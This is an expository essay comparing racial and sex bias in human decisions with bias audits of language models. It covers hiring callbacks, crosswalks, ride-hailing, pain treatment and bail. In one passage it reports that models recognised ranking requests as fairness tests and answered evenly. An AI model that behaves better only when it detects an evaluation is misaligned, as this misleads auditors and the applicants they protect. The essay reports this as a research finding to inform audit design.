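An average gap of 2.1 percentage points between the contact rates of white and Black applicants could mean that every company discriminates a little or that a few discriminate a lot. Kline and colleagues could distinguish between these because they sent each company about a thousand applications. The gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, almost as large as the average. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the least discriminatory fifth for under 5%. Discrimination was about as concentrated among these companies as income is among American households.

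The gap varied more by industry than by location. It averaged 4.0 points at car dealers and auto-service companies, 2.7 at restaurants and about 1.0 at banks. Companies that handled callbacks centrally had much smaller gaps, perhaps because rules replaced the discretion of individual managers. Federal contractors also had smaller gaps, although Bertrand and Mullainathan had found no such difference twenty years earlier.

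The relevant baseline for an employer is therefore the gap in the process that a screening tool would replace, rather than a national average. Suppose a tool has a gap of 1.5 points, which is smaller than the gap at the average large company. It would cut the gap by more than half at a typical car dealer but increase it by half at a typical bank.

For sex, the average is even less useful because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Men and women received almost exactly the same share of contacts overall, but clothing stores favoured women by 6.1 percentage points on average, and wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by 3.4. A tool that favoured neither sex would barely change the national average but would still remove a good deal of discrimination in both directions.

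One company's gap is hard to measure precisely, even with a thousand applications. The standard error for a single company was often around 2 points, as large as the average gap. The researchers therefore adjusted each company's estimate towards the general pattern, moving noisier estimates further. This correction reduced one auto company's measured gap from 7.4 points to 4.9. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a threshold at which they would expect about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. They later used the results to build a report card on the firms, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

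The "human" baseline may also contain some software. Of the 108 companies, 83 took applications through an outside provider's system, and such providers often advertise automated screening. The experiment recorded what the employer did, whether a person or a program made the choice. The choice of provider explained little of the difference between companies. (The paper puts it at 0.1% of the variation, but this looks like a slipped decimal point, and its own figures give about 10%.)

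### What the gap does and doesn't measure

A correspondence study estimates the average effect, across the jobs in its sample, of changing the name on an otherwise equivalent application. It cannot detect disparate impact, because the researchers have removed the differences in schooling, experience and location through which a neutral rule could hurt one group.

A résumé experiment also covers only the first stage of hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that they could not translate their callback gap into a gap in job offers or pay. The method cannot detect bias in interviews or in jobs that people find through friends. An AI tool that closes the callback gap could leave the hiring gap unchanged if managers then reject the same people in person.

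Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, objects that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, while the discrimination workers face depends on where they apply. If Black applicants can avoid the worst employers, random applications overstate the discrimination they face. The objection is fair in principle, but it requires applicants to know which employers to avoid. Kline and colleagues suggest that applicants may know which employers discriminate by sex, since many people can guess how a women's clothing store hires, but may know much less about which discriminate by race.

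A name can also suggest a social class. In Massachusetts, about 92% of babies with the white names used in the 2004 experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% for the Black girls' names and 67% for the Black boys' names. If employers were reacting to class alone, Black names from better-educated families should have received more callbacks than other Black names, but they didn't. Applicants named Aisha got callbacks 2.2% of the time and those named Latonya 9.1%, even though most babies named Aisha had mothers who had finished high school and fewer than a third of those named Latonya did.

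Each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés, so the rates for those names are rough. Kline and colleagues used far more names and likewise found no clear differences between names of the same race and sex. Neither test completely rules out class as an explanation, because employers may assume that anyone with a distinctively Black name comes from a poorer family. Such an employer would still be treating people differently because of a racial cue, but the gap might be a different size for a Black applicant called Emily.

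### When equal résumés give misleading gaps

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a subtler objection in the early 1990s. Researchers can make two résumés equal, but employers also care about traits that résumés don't show, such as reliability. Even if employers think both groups are equally reliable on average, they may think one group varies more. Neumark explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) that this perceived difference alone can produce spurious evidence of discrimination in either direction.

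A small model shows how. Suppose employers call applicants back according to the chance that their total quality, visible and hidden, clears a bar:

callback rate = Φ[(résumé quality − bar − penalty) ÷ spread]

Φ converts a distance from the bar into a share of a bell curve. The spread is how much employers think hidden quality varies within a group, and the penalty is how far they mark down an applicant for belonging to it. A researcher who wants to know about prejudice is looking for the penalty, but sees only the callback rates. Here are two invented sets of employers:

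| What employers think | Résumé 1 point below the bar | Résumé half a point below |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty; spread of 1 for white applicants, 0.8 for Black | White 15.9%, Black 10.6% | White 30.9%, Black 26.6% |
| Penalty of 0.25 for Black applicants; spread of 1 for white, 1.25 for Black | White 15.9%, Black 15.9% | White 30.9%, Black 27.4% |

With the weaker résumé, the employers in the top row apply no penalty but have a callback gap of 5.3 percentage points, while those in the bottom row apply a penalty but call back both groups at the same rate. When a résumé falls below the bar, only applicants with unusually good hidden qualities clear it, so the group whose hidden qualities vary more has an advantage. When a résumé is above the bar, the other group has the advantage. If the researchers had sent the top-row employers résumés one point above the bar, 84.1% of white applicants and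 89.4% of Black applicants would have received a callback, and the same employers would have seemed to favour Black applicants.

Neumark's correction uses the second column of results. When the callback rates in the top row are converted back into distances, the better résumé moves white applicants by 0.5 and Black applicants by 0.625. If half a point of résumé quality is worth the same in both groups, the difference must come from the spread, and dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives the correct ratio of the Black applicants' spread to the white applicants', 0.8. Multiplying the Black applicants' distance for the weaker résumé, −1.25, by 0.8 gives −1, which is the white applicants' distance, so the penalty is zero. In the bottom row the movements are 0.5 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.25, and the same arithmetic recovers the hidden penalty of 0.25.

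The correction needs résumés of varying quality, which many studies do not include. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied résumé quality, and Neumark applied the correction to their data. Better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. In the model, a weak response to quality implies a large spread, which would help Black applicants when callback rates are this low. The raw gap would therefore understate discrimination, if anything.

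That inference assumes that employers value the same qualifications equally in both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that busy recruiters may stop reading when they see a Black name, which would violate this assumption. The recruiters would then never learn about the better qualifications, and their weak response would not be evidence about spread. A study that varies several qualifications can partly check the assumption, because if it holds, each qualification should imply the same ratio.

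The objection is serious for economists who want to separate prejudice from other motives. It is less serious in law, where an employer who rejects a Black applicant because of a belief about how much Black applicants vary has still treated that person differently because of race. To compare people with AI, researchers must give both applications of the same quality for equally selective jobs. Otherwise the two gaps could differ even if people and software followed the same rule.

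### Pedestrians and passengers

Researchers have run similar experiments on drivers, using pedestrians instead of résumés. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had three Black and three white men cross at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. The men dressed alike and followed the same routine at the kerb. Over 88 crossings, about twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men before one yielded, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

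This is evidence of how drivers really behave, since they did not know that anyone was studying them. But it comes from six men at one place, so the way one of them stood or looked at traffic could affect the result. The six men also knew they were in an experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan raise both problems about hiring audits that send actors to interviews, and the main reason to use fictitious résumés instead is to avoid these problems.

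Ride-hailing apps show drivers the passenger's name, so researchers can run something closer to a correspondence study. Ge, Knittel and colleagues had research assistants request nearly 1,500 rides in Seattle and Boston. In Boston, each assistant used accounts under both Black-sounding and white-sounding names, and Uber drivers cancelled more than twice as often on riders with Black-sounding names. In Seattle, Black passengers waited up to 35% longer for a driver to accept.

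Cancellations were a useful measure for Uber because its drivers saw a passenger's name only after accepting a ride. Lyft showed drivers the name beforehand, so a driver who wanted to avoid a passenger could ignore the request. Counting only cancellations would have made Lyft look fair whether or not it was. Any comparison with software must also measure the point where unequal treatment can occur.

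A robotaxi has no driver who could cancel a trip after reading the passenger's name. A test for bias against passengers would have to use matched accounts that request the same trips at the same times, and compare waiting times, prices, refusals and where the service picks people up. A company that treats every account equally could still serve some neighbourhoods badly, which is a question of disparate impact.

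The pedestrian test can be applied more directly to robotaxis. Matched pedestrians of different races would approach the same crosswalks in random order, in daylight and after dark, and observers would record whether each robotaxi yielded, how soon it braked and how close it came. They would record the same measures for human drivers on the same streets during the same hours. Several people would have to represent each group, so that the result did not depend on how one person walked, and the observers should judge the braking from recordings that conceal who was crossing.

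The test would also have to be much larger than the one in Portland. Researchers would need roughly 680 encounters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yielding 90% and 85% of the time, even if each encounter were independent. They would have to record the software version, because an update halfway through could change the car's behaviour. There appears to be no published field test of this kind on robotaxis. Testing whether detection software finds dark-skinned people in photographs is useful but doesn't measure how a car responds to them, because a car can detect two people equally well and still brake later for one of them.

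### What clinicians say they would do

Researchers cannot easily send doctors hundreds of fictitious patients, because injuries such as broken legs are hard to fake. Much of the experimental evidence on clinicians therefore comes from vignettes, which are written or filmed cases where only the patient's race or sex changes.

In the most famous example, Schulman and colleagues (1999) showed 720 doctors filmed interviews with actors who described chest pain, and asked whether they would refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, a test for blocked heart arteries. The study reported an odds ratio of 0.6 for Black patients compared with white patients, and the same for women compared with men. News reports misinterpreted these lower odds as meaning that doctors were 40% less likely to refer Black patients and women.

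Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch reanalysed the figures later that year. The doctors had referred 78.8% of Black women and 90.6% of each of the other three groups (white men, white women and Black men), so the difference in the data was real but confined to Black women. Averaging the two Black groups gives 84.7%, which is 7% lower than the rate for white patients. The odds ratio of about 0.6 makes the gap look much larger because odds compare referrals with non-referrals, in this case 84.7 to 15.3 for Black patients and 90.6 to 9.4 for white patients.

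To look for a cause of unequal pain treatment, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked white medical students and residents to assess a Black and a white patient in written cases, and to say whether they believed false statements such as that Black people have thicker skin. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) summarises the results: half endorsed such false beliefs, and those who did rated the Black patient's pain lower. Trainees who rejected the statements did not show this pattern, and if anything rated the Black patient's pain higher. The study is good evidence that false beliefs are associated with biased judgments, but it does not provide an average bias for doctors in general that an AI system could be compared with.

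Answers to a vignette are weaker evidence of how people behave than a field audit. Participants know that someone is studying them, and a doctor who guesses the purpose can give the answer that looks fair. They also don't face a crowded waiting room or anxious relatives, so any bias that grows with tiredness or haste may not appear. Vignettes can also exaggerate bias, because a short case with few other details can make a patient's race more prominent than it would be in a long consultation. Their advantage is that researchers can give exactly the same case to clinicians and to language models, as Young and Matthews did with several models, although this compares only their answers.

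Records of real care show what clinicians did, but not for identical patients. Young and Matthews describe an emergency-department study in which men and women reported similar pain, yet 60% of the women and 67% of the men received a painkiller, and 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. Some of that difference could reflect different illnesses or different wishes about treatment. In a vignette study of back pain that they also describe, female clinicians, but not male ones, gave women higher ratings for antidepressants and mental-health referrals. The two studies would give a developer quite different human baselines for sex bias in pain care.

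## Running the same bias tests on AI systems

Researchers can also run correspondence studies on language models. These studies can include tens of thousands of applications because models respond immediately and the tests don't waste recruiters' time.

Gao and colleagues closely followed the design of the largest American employer study. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, sampled to match the companies in that study, and made four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The researchers had each of 14 models act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone screen, with one applicant shown at a time. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero.

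### Counting the pairs that split

When both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the callback gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, accepting only the white applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443.

callback gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way, and there would be about 698 of each kind. McNemar's test measures how far the real counts are from that even split:

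χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a believable explanation here. (The test treats pairs as independent, though four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues allowed for this and reached the same conclusion.)

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, with 1,460 split pairs going to the white applicant and 2,183 to the Black one. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap, with 871 going to the white applicant and 904 to the Black one (χ² = 0.58).

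The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and one old model is weak evidence for a trend.

### Are the models fairer than employers?

Eleven of the 13 later models had a racial gap of about one point or less, compared with 2.1 points at the large employers that Kline and colleagues tested. This suggests that most newer models, when they have to give a one-word answer about a short profile, react less to names than those employers did. It does not show that the models are fairer than human employers.

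The employers and the models had different tasks. The employers received full applications for real vacancies and could offer only a limited number of interviews. The models received a short profile and the company, job title, location and date of the advertisement, with no description of the work and no limit on callbacks. GPT-3.5-turbo had a callback rate of 91%, and the lowest rate among the models was 13%. The employers contacted about 24% of applicants.

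These base rates make the size of a gap hard to interpret:

| | Large employers | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rate, white names | 25.1% | about 92.1% | about 40.5% |
| Callback rate, Black names | 23.0% | about 89.9% | about 43.5% |
| Gap in points | 2.1 | 2.1 | −3.0 |
| Extra callbacks for the favoured group | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Extra rejections for the other group | 3% | 27% | 5% |

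GPT-3.5-turbo looks about as biased as the employers when bias is measured by the percentage-point gap in callback rates, much fairer when measured by the ratio of callback rates, and much more biased when measured by the ratio of rejection rates. The bell-curve model from Neumark's work on résumé studies can put the two on one scale by converting each callback rate into a distance from the callback threshold. The gap between groups is then about 0.07 standard deviations for the employers and 0.13 for GPT-3.5-turbo, nearly twice as large, assuming that hidden quality varies equally in both groups. GPT-3.5-turbo also accepts 91% of applicants, so it does little screening.

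Like other résumé experiments, both studies stop at the first callback. Gao and colleagues also tested the models on their own, with a fixed prompt and, for the newest OpenAI models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A commercial product may add its own scoring rules, rank applicants against each other and pass a shortlist to a recruiter, and any of these steps could widen or narrow the gap.

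A gap that favours Black applicants is also unequal treatment. Llama-3.1-8B gave Black names 7% more callbacks, almost as large an advantage as the employers gave white names. Compensating for bias later in hiring is a weak defence of this gap, because nobody designed it for that purpose and it would apply equally at employers that have no such bias. Gao and colleagues rightly count a gap in either direction as a failure.

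### The noise floor

A model can give different answers about the same applicant when the same prompt is run again. The *noise floor* is how often this happens. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for clinical decisions by running 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a language model that handled triage, tests, treatment and paperwork in turn. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Five other models had overall noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7%.

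Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often the decision changes when the researchers change the patient's race or sex. If a model gives a treatment with probability *p*, two identical runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision,

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

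A flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence that a model is fair. Suppose a model prescribes a painkiller to 10% of Black patients and 20% of white patients with the same symptoms. Two runs of the same prompt would disagree 18% of the time for Black patients and 32% of the time for white patients, so the average noise floor is 25%. Changing only the patient's race adds the square of the difference between the two prescribing rates, which is 1%. The expected flip rate is then 26%, one percentage point above the noise floor, even though white patients are twice as likely to get the drug.

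Counting the flips in each direction separately solves much of this problem. In the same example, the white patient alone gets the drug in 18% of pairs and the Black patient alone in 8%, which gives the full ten-point difference. McNemar's test uses these directional counts, but it can still miss a bias that favours one group in some cases and the other group in others.

Gao and colleagues treated their models as deterministic because the temperature was zero, and did not report repeating any prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a company-hosted model still gave different answers to the same prompt at that setting. Random changes should affect Black and white names about equally, so they cannot easily explain a split of 953 to 443, though they could explain many of the split pairs in models with no clear gap.

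### Which cue tells the model who someone is?

A name is only one way to signal race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names with explicit labels, earlier conversations by Black or white users, and African American dialect. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, all on questions where race and sex should not affect the answer.

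Different cues often gave opposite results. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed a clear advantage for Black users while another showed a clear disadvantage. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex.

Models may not connect a name with a race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified users labelled as Black 99.3% of the time, but users with typically Black names only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list of names. Name tests may still be useful, because a model can respond to a name without being able to classify it, but a small gap could result from names being a weak cue for race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked how people perceived their names before sending any résumés, and an audit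 of a model needs a similar check.

Dialect has the opposite problem, because it changes more than the writer's apparent race. One model never classified dialect users as Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. The wording itself may have caused this. Such a model would still treat many Black users differently, but the audit could not show that their race was the reason.

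The result can even depend on which names are chosen to represent each group. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that changing how they matched Black and white names for frequency could reverse which group the models favoured in most tests.

### Rating, choosing or ranking

Results also depend on the form of the question. Lukk (2026) found that models assessing applications for charitable aid favoured minority applicants when they rated applications one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, which rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants.

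The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. The order of the list did matter. The first applicant gained 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost, although the data are not enough to show that order had a larger effect than race. If an audit always listed the white applicant first, this effect could look like racial bias.

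Models may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under names from different racial groups, and the models ranked the applications equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the applications differed in quality, which disguised the comparison. Employers in a correspondence study don't know they are being tested, so an obvious test of a model is more like asking a recruiter whether they discriminate.

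Two audits of GPT-3.5 found opposite gender biases, which shows how much can depend on the method. Gao and colleagues asked the model for a yes or no, and it favoured men. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked it to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, and it gave women 0.45 points more than men. The résumés, the jobs and possibly the version of the model also differed, so the scoring scale may not fully explain the results. A vendor could accurately cite either study, and its conclusion about how the model treats women would depend on which one it chose.

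Whether a model favors women or men can depend on the outcome measured, even within one study. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for them. Some models recommended about 89 cents for women for every dollar they recommended for men.

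Comparisons between models are also unstable. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten leading models. The tests detected bias but mostly ranked the models differently. On age, models favoured younger candidates in a hiring test, but another forced-choice test showed the opposite preference. Because the ranking depends so much on the test, a result from one test is poor evidence that a model is fairer than people.

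### Pain treatment: what a null result can show

Young and Matthews ran one of the most careful of these audits, on pain treatment. They varied a patient's race and sex, through either an explicit label or a name, and kept everything else the same. Their first study gave six invented cases to four models. The second covered 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases written by a clinician. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids.

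The second study made 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient. At a 5% threshold, about 69 of 1,386 independent tests would look significant even if no model treated anyone differently, so Young and Matthews applied a correction. No comparison remained significant after it. With a weaker correction applied within each configuration, six were significant, and all six favoured Black patients.

But a non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one. In the first study, six cases were too few to exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. The emergency-department study described earlier found an 11-point gap between men and women in real care. The first study could have missed a gap that large, so it cannot show that the models were fairer than clinicians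 on opioids.

To show that two groups receive nearly equal treatment, researchers must choose a margin too small to matter and then show that the whole plausible range of the difference lies inside it. Young and Matthews did this for pain ratings. Every difference was within one point on the ten-point scale. On the clinician's 50 cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point, which is good evidence of nearly equal treatment on that task.

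The opioid results were weaker even in the second study. Of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid, 170 were within five percentage points, but including all of them would require a margin of about 16 points. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered an opioid to at least 95% of the white men. No other group could have a much higher rate, so near-equality in those configurations is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a closer decision.

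A pilot had a more basic flaw because it gave the models the patient's own pain rating, which they repeated in 61% to 100% of their answers. It showed almost no bias because the models made almost no judgements of their own. Young and Matthews removed the rating before the main experiments.

Using two names per group also prevented a probable false alarm. The model Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one white man's name, Greg Baker. When the other groups were compared only with the second name, Todd Walsh, the average difference was 0.01 points instead of 0.13. If Greg Baker had been the only white man's name, the audit might have reported a bias against white men in the model's pain ratings.

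The largest differences were between models. One model recommended the high opioid dose for 6% of white men in the clinician's cases, and another recommended it for 93%. Even two copies of Gemma 3 12B, running on different systems and at different numerical precision, chose the high dose at rates about 25 percentage points apart. An audit of one copy is therefore weak evidence about how another will treat patients, even if both treat racial groups alike.

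### Audits that do find bias

Several audits have found substantial bias. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that convert documents into numbers and rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and female names in 11.1%. Black men did worst. The 85.1% is a share of tests, so it does not mean that the models chose white applicants 85% of the time or that the typical gap was large. It is still strong evidence against using those models to screen résumés, though they date from 2024 or earlier and work differently from the chat models that Gao and colleagues tested.

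An and colleagues found a bias that averaging scores by race would have hidden. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points above white men with similar résumés and Black men 0.30 points below them. These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but they can affect who passes because many applicants score close to any cutoff. With a pass mark of 80, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable white men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, reports that all five models they tested favoured women and most penalised Black men.

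The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates with explicit race labels. One version of each advertisement welcomed underrepresented groups, while the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The second version reduced the average score for Black candidates from 8.45 to 6.25 out of 10 and for white candidates from 7.16 to 6.16.

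Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for candidates who are not white, but that description is incomplete. Black candidates lost more because they started higher, and they finished about level with white candidates. The clearest racial gap was under the welcoming advertisement, where white candidates scored 1.3 points lower than Black candidates. An employer that tested its model with only the second version of the advertisement would have found almost no gap between the two groups.

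Together, these studies give little support to the claim that current models generally reproduce employers' preference for white names, or to the claim that models are neutral. Most of the null results come from short tasks, and a model that passes one can fail when the applicants, the advertisement or the question changes.

### Giving people and models the same cases

Most of these audits compare a model with human results from other studies. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, improved on this by giving two chatbots 19 written cases that earlier researchers had put to clinicians. They report that in one heart disease case, 52% of clinicians recommended clot-dissolving treatment for a Black man and 48% for a white man. One of the chatbots recommended it only for the white man.

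This apparent racial bias may be due to chance, because Kim and colleagues saved only the chatbot's first answer to each version. If it recommended the treatment half the time regardless of race, two single answers would disagree half the time. Comparing one answer with the average of many clinicians also makes the chatbot look more extreme than it may be. The human figures are doubtful too. They come from 114 and 106 clinicians, which add up to the 220 given as the total for each man, so they may be two parts of one sample rather than two separate rates.

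A more realistic comparison includes people who use the software to make decisions. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with and without suggestions from a simulated AI system. People choosing alone showed little bias, but when the suggestions were racially biased, their choices were biased in the same way. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees the model's recommendation first.

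The people who chose alone and the large employers are also different human baselines, so a model with a small gap could look worse than the people who chose alone and better than the employers.

### When every employer uses the same model

An average gap also doesn't measure how often every employer rejects the same applicant, which can differ between people and software. Suppose a qualified applicant has a résumé that half of all recruiters would reject, and applies to ten employers. If the recruiters decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten employers instead use one model that rejects half of such applicants and always gives the same applicant the same answer, the chance is 50%.

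Applicants receive five callbacks on average in both cases, and the callback gap between groups could be zero in both. But in the second case, half the applicants receive no callbacks. An audit that submits each résumé only once cannot detect this difference.

Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed mathematically that employers' combined hiring can also get worse if they all adopt the same algorithm. This can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement, because an independent second opinion would have found good applicants whom the algorithm missed. Bommasani and colleagues applied this concern to hiring in their study of pymetrics, which many employers use. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, proposed a measure that divides the share of people who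 fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. In the example above, the ratio is about 500.

Real recruiters are not fully independent, because they read the same résumé and often share the same prejudices. Employers that buy the same software may also set different requirements or pass marks, so the true ratio would be much lower. Randomness in a model's answers would lower it further, but would make each decision more arbitrary. The risk depends on how many employers share one system and how similarly they configure it. This is also a legal question, and Gao and colleagues note that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims of race, sex and age discrimination.

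To compare people and software on this point, researchers would have to send the same applications to many employers and count how many are rejected by every employer. Correspondence studies usually report the average callback rate instead.

### What a valid comparison requires

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a study that uses profiles from the freelance marketplace Malt, explains how researchers could put a model and human recruiters through a comparable experiment. For the result to support a claim that the model is fairer, five things have to match:

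1. The cases. Recruiters and the model should judge the same applicants for the same jobs, with the same information. The applicants should vary in quality, because a gap can disappear when everyone is clearly good enough.
2. The cue. Both should see the same names or labels, with several names for each group, and the researchers should check that both associate them with the intended group.
3. The decision stage. A model's answer about a phone screen can be compared with a recruiter's decision about a phone screen, but not with a job offer.
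4. The outcome scale. If recruiters can call back only a quarter of applicants, the model should face the same limit.
5. The deployed configuration. The test should cover the product as employers use it, including its prompt, settings, pass mark and any person who reviews its output.

A neutral control shows how much the results vary from noise alone. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a résumé-ranking system with several measures of fairness. One of the borderline warnings appeared for the neutral version, to which they had added no demographic cue. Without that control, they might have blamed a similar warning elsewhere on bias.

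Researchers should then test the difference between the human gap and the model's gap directly. Suppose recruiters have a gap of 2.0 points and the model has a gap of 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.5. The difference is 1.2 points, with a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. Its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6, so the experiment has not shown that the model is fairer, even though the recruiters' gap is statistically significant and the model's is not. Reporting only those two significance results could easily lead readers to conclude that AI removes bias.

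## Records of past decisions: courts, lending and hiring

Courts, lenders and employers have records of real decisions, and often of what happened afterwards. Researchers use these records to estimate whether an algorithm would have decided better or more fairly than the people did. Experiments with fictitious applicants can show whether people and software treat equal cases equally, but they can't show which applicants would have done the job well.

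### The missing outcomes

Much of this research concerns bail. Shortly after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law bases this decision on a prediction of whether a released defendant would miss a court date or, in most states, commit another crime. An algorithm can make the same prediction from the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge.

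It is hard to tell from court records which of the two predicts better, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem. Here is an invented court with 1,000 defendants:

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 650 people, of whom 65 missed court | 100 people, of whom 40 missed court |
| Judge jailed | 100 people, outcome unknown | 150 people, outcome unknown |

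The judge released 750 people, of whom 105 missed court. The algorithm would also release 750 people, including 650 of those the judge released and 100 whom the judge detained. Of the 650, 65 missed court, but it is unknown how many of the 100 would have. If they missed court at the same rate as the 650, ten of them would, and the algorithm's total would be 75, which is 29% below the judge's.

But the judge saw those 100 people in person and may have had good reasons for jailing them that aren't in the records. If 40 of them would have missed court, the judge and the algorithm are equally good. If all 100 would have, the algorithm's total is 165. The records alone show only that the total is between 65 and 165, a range of 100 because there are 100 people whom only the algorithm would release.

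Lenders have the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to improve its decisions with machine learning. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved, so D'Amour could check the software's predictions when it was stricter than the officers, but not when it was more generous. A bad approval costs the lender money and appears in its records. A mistaken refusal mostly harms the applicant, and a lender that judges its officers or its software by repayment alone will miss that harm.

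A lender can run an experiment to estimate how often refused applicants would have defaulted. Suppose it approves 100 applicants chosen at random from those its officers refused but the software would accept. If 12 default, the default rate for the whole group is probably between 6% and 18%. The lender can compare that with the default rate among people whom the officers approved but the software would refuse. If the two groups are the same size, the comparison shows whether the officers or the software pick safer borrowers, because they agree about everyone else.

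### Lenient and strict judges

In a large city, whether a defendant is released depends partly on chance, because the judge who hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, and some judges release far more people than others. This resembles an experiment that releases defendants at random, which a court could hardly run. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this variation to compare judges with an algorithm, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

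They trained the algorithm on released defendants and tested it on cases it had not seen. State law told New York judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the algorithm predicted that. (The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, which makes its headline results easy to misread.)

Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest. Of those they released, 56% missed court, compared with 15% of all released defendants. This could mean that the judges misjudged the risk, or that they recognised it and still thought jail too harsh. To find out which, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones:

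1. They took the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, so they knew the outcome for every one of them.
2. They simulated jailing more of these people, starting with those whom the algorithm rated riskiest, until the release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges.
3. They compared the missed court dates that remained with the stricter judges' actual results.

The second most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate 6.6 percentage points lower than the most lenient fifth, and 9.9% fewer missed court dates. By jailing the same number of additional people, the algorithm would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. The stricter judges could have chosen all their additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The judges were therefore misjudging which defendants were riskiest as well as tolerating risk. None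 of these comparisons requires a guess about what a jailed person would have done.

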